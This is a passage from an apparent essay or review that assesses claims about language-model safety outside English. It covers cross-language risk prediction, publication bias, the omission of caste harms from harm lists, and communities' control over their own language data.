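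The claim of unmeasured risk has the best support. It doesn't depend on English being generally safer, and the models that did worse in English support it as much as those that did better. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which answers would be safe in a language they had left out, so the risk isn't completely unknown. A stricter test could use Lucas and colleagues' suggested sample of 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of the six Joshi classes. Researchers could test a model in those languages, use the results to predict its rates in other languages, publish the predictions and then run the remaining tests. Accurate predictions for several new models would mean developers could safely leave many languages untested for the harms on the list.

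The claim that risk is greater outside English was well supported for the models of 2023. For current models it holds in many cases but not as a general rule. Published results may also make the claim look stronger than it is because researchers are more likely to publish a successful attack or a large gap than a null result, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test would use human graders, equivalent requests written by native speakers, and harmless requests to measure over-refusal. If most models then did equally well in Hausa and English, the claim would be false, but the field would still have been wrong to assume that result without testing.

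People could be unjustly excluded even if harmful-response rates were the same in every language. People in Dodoma, for example, might have no influence over which harms developers count, even if the tests score all the counted harms equally well. Measurements alone can't prove this version of the argument, because it also requires a judgment about fairness. If the list omits a harm because nobody anywhere has noticed it, the omission is what Fricker would call bad luck rather than injustice.

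Lucas and colleagues argue for this version on historical grounds. They describe the dominance of English in training data and safety tests as continuing colonial hierarchies of knowledge, and cite an estimate that 92.65% of GPT-3's training text was in English. That figure shows a large imbalance, but not who caused it or whether anyone tried and failed to correct it. The omission of caste is more direct evidence, because Indian experts had a name for the harm and ranked it first after only two days of workshops.

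Some communities don't want developers to collect their language. Lucas and colleagues point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control over their language data, and propose that communities should be able to allow research on their data but forbid commercial use. A language may therefore be missing from a safety dataset because its speakers refused, and it would be wrong to count that absence as an injustice.
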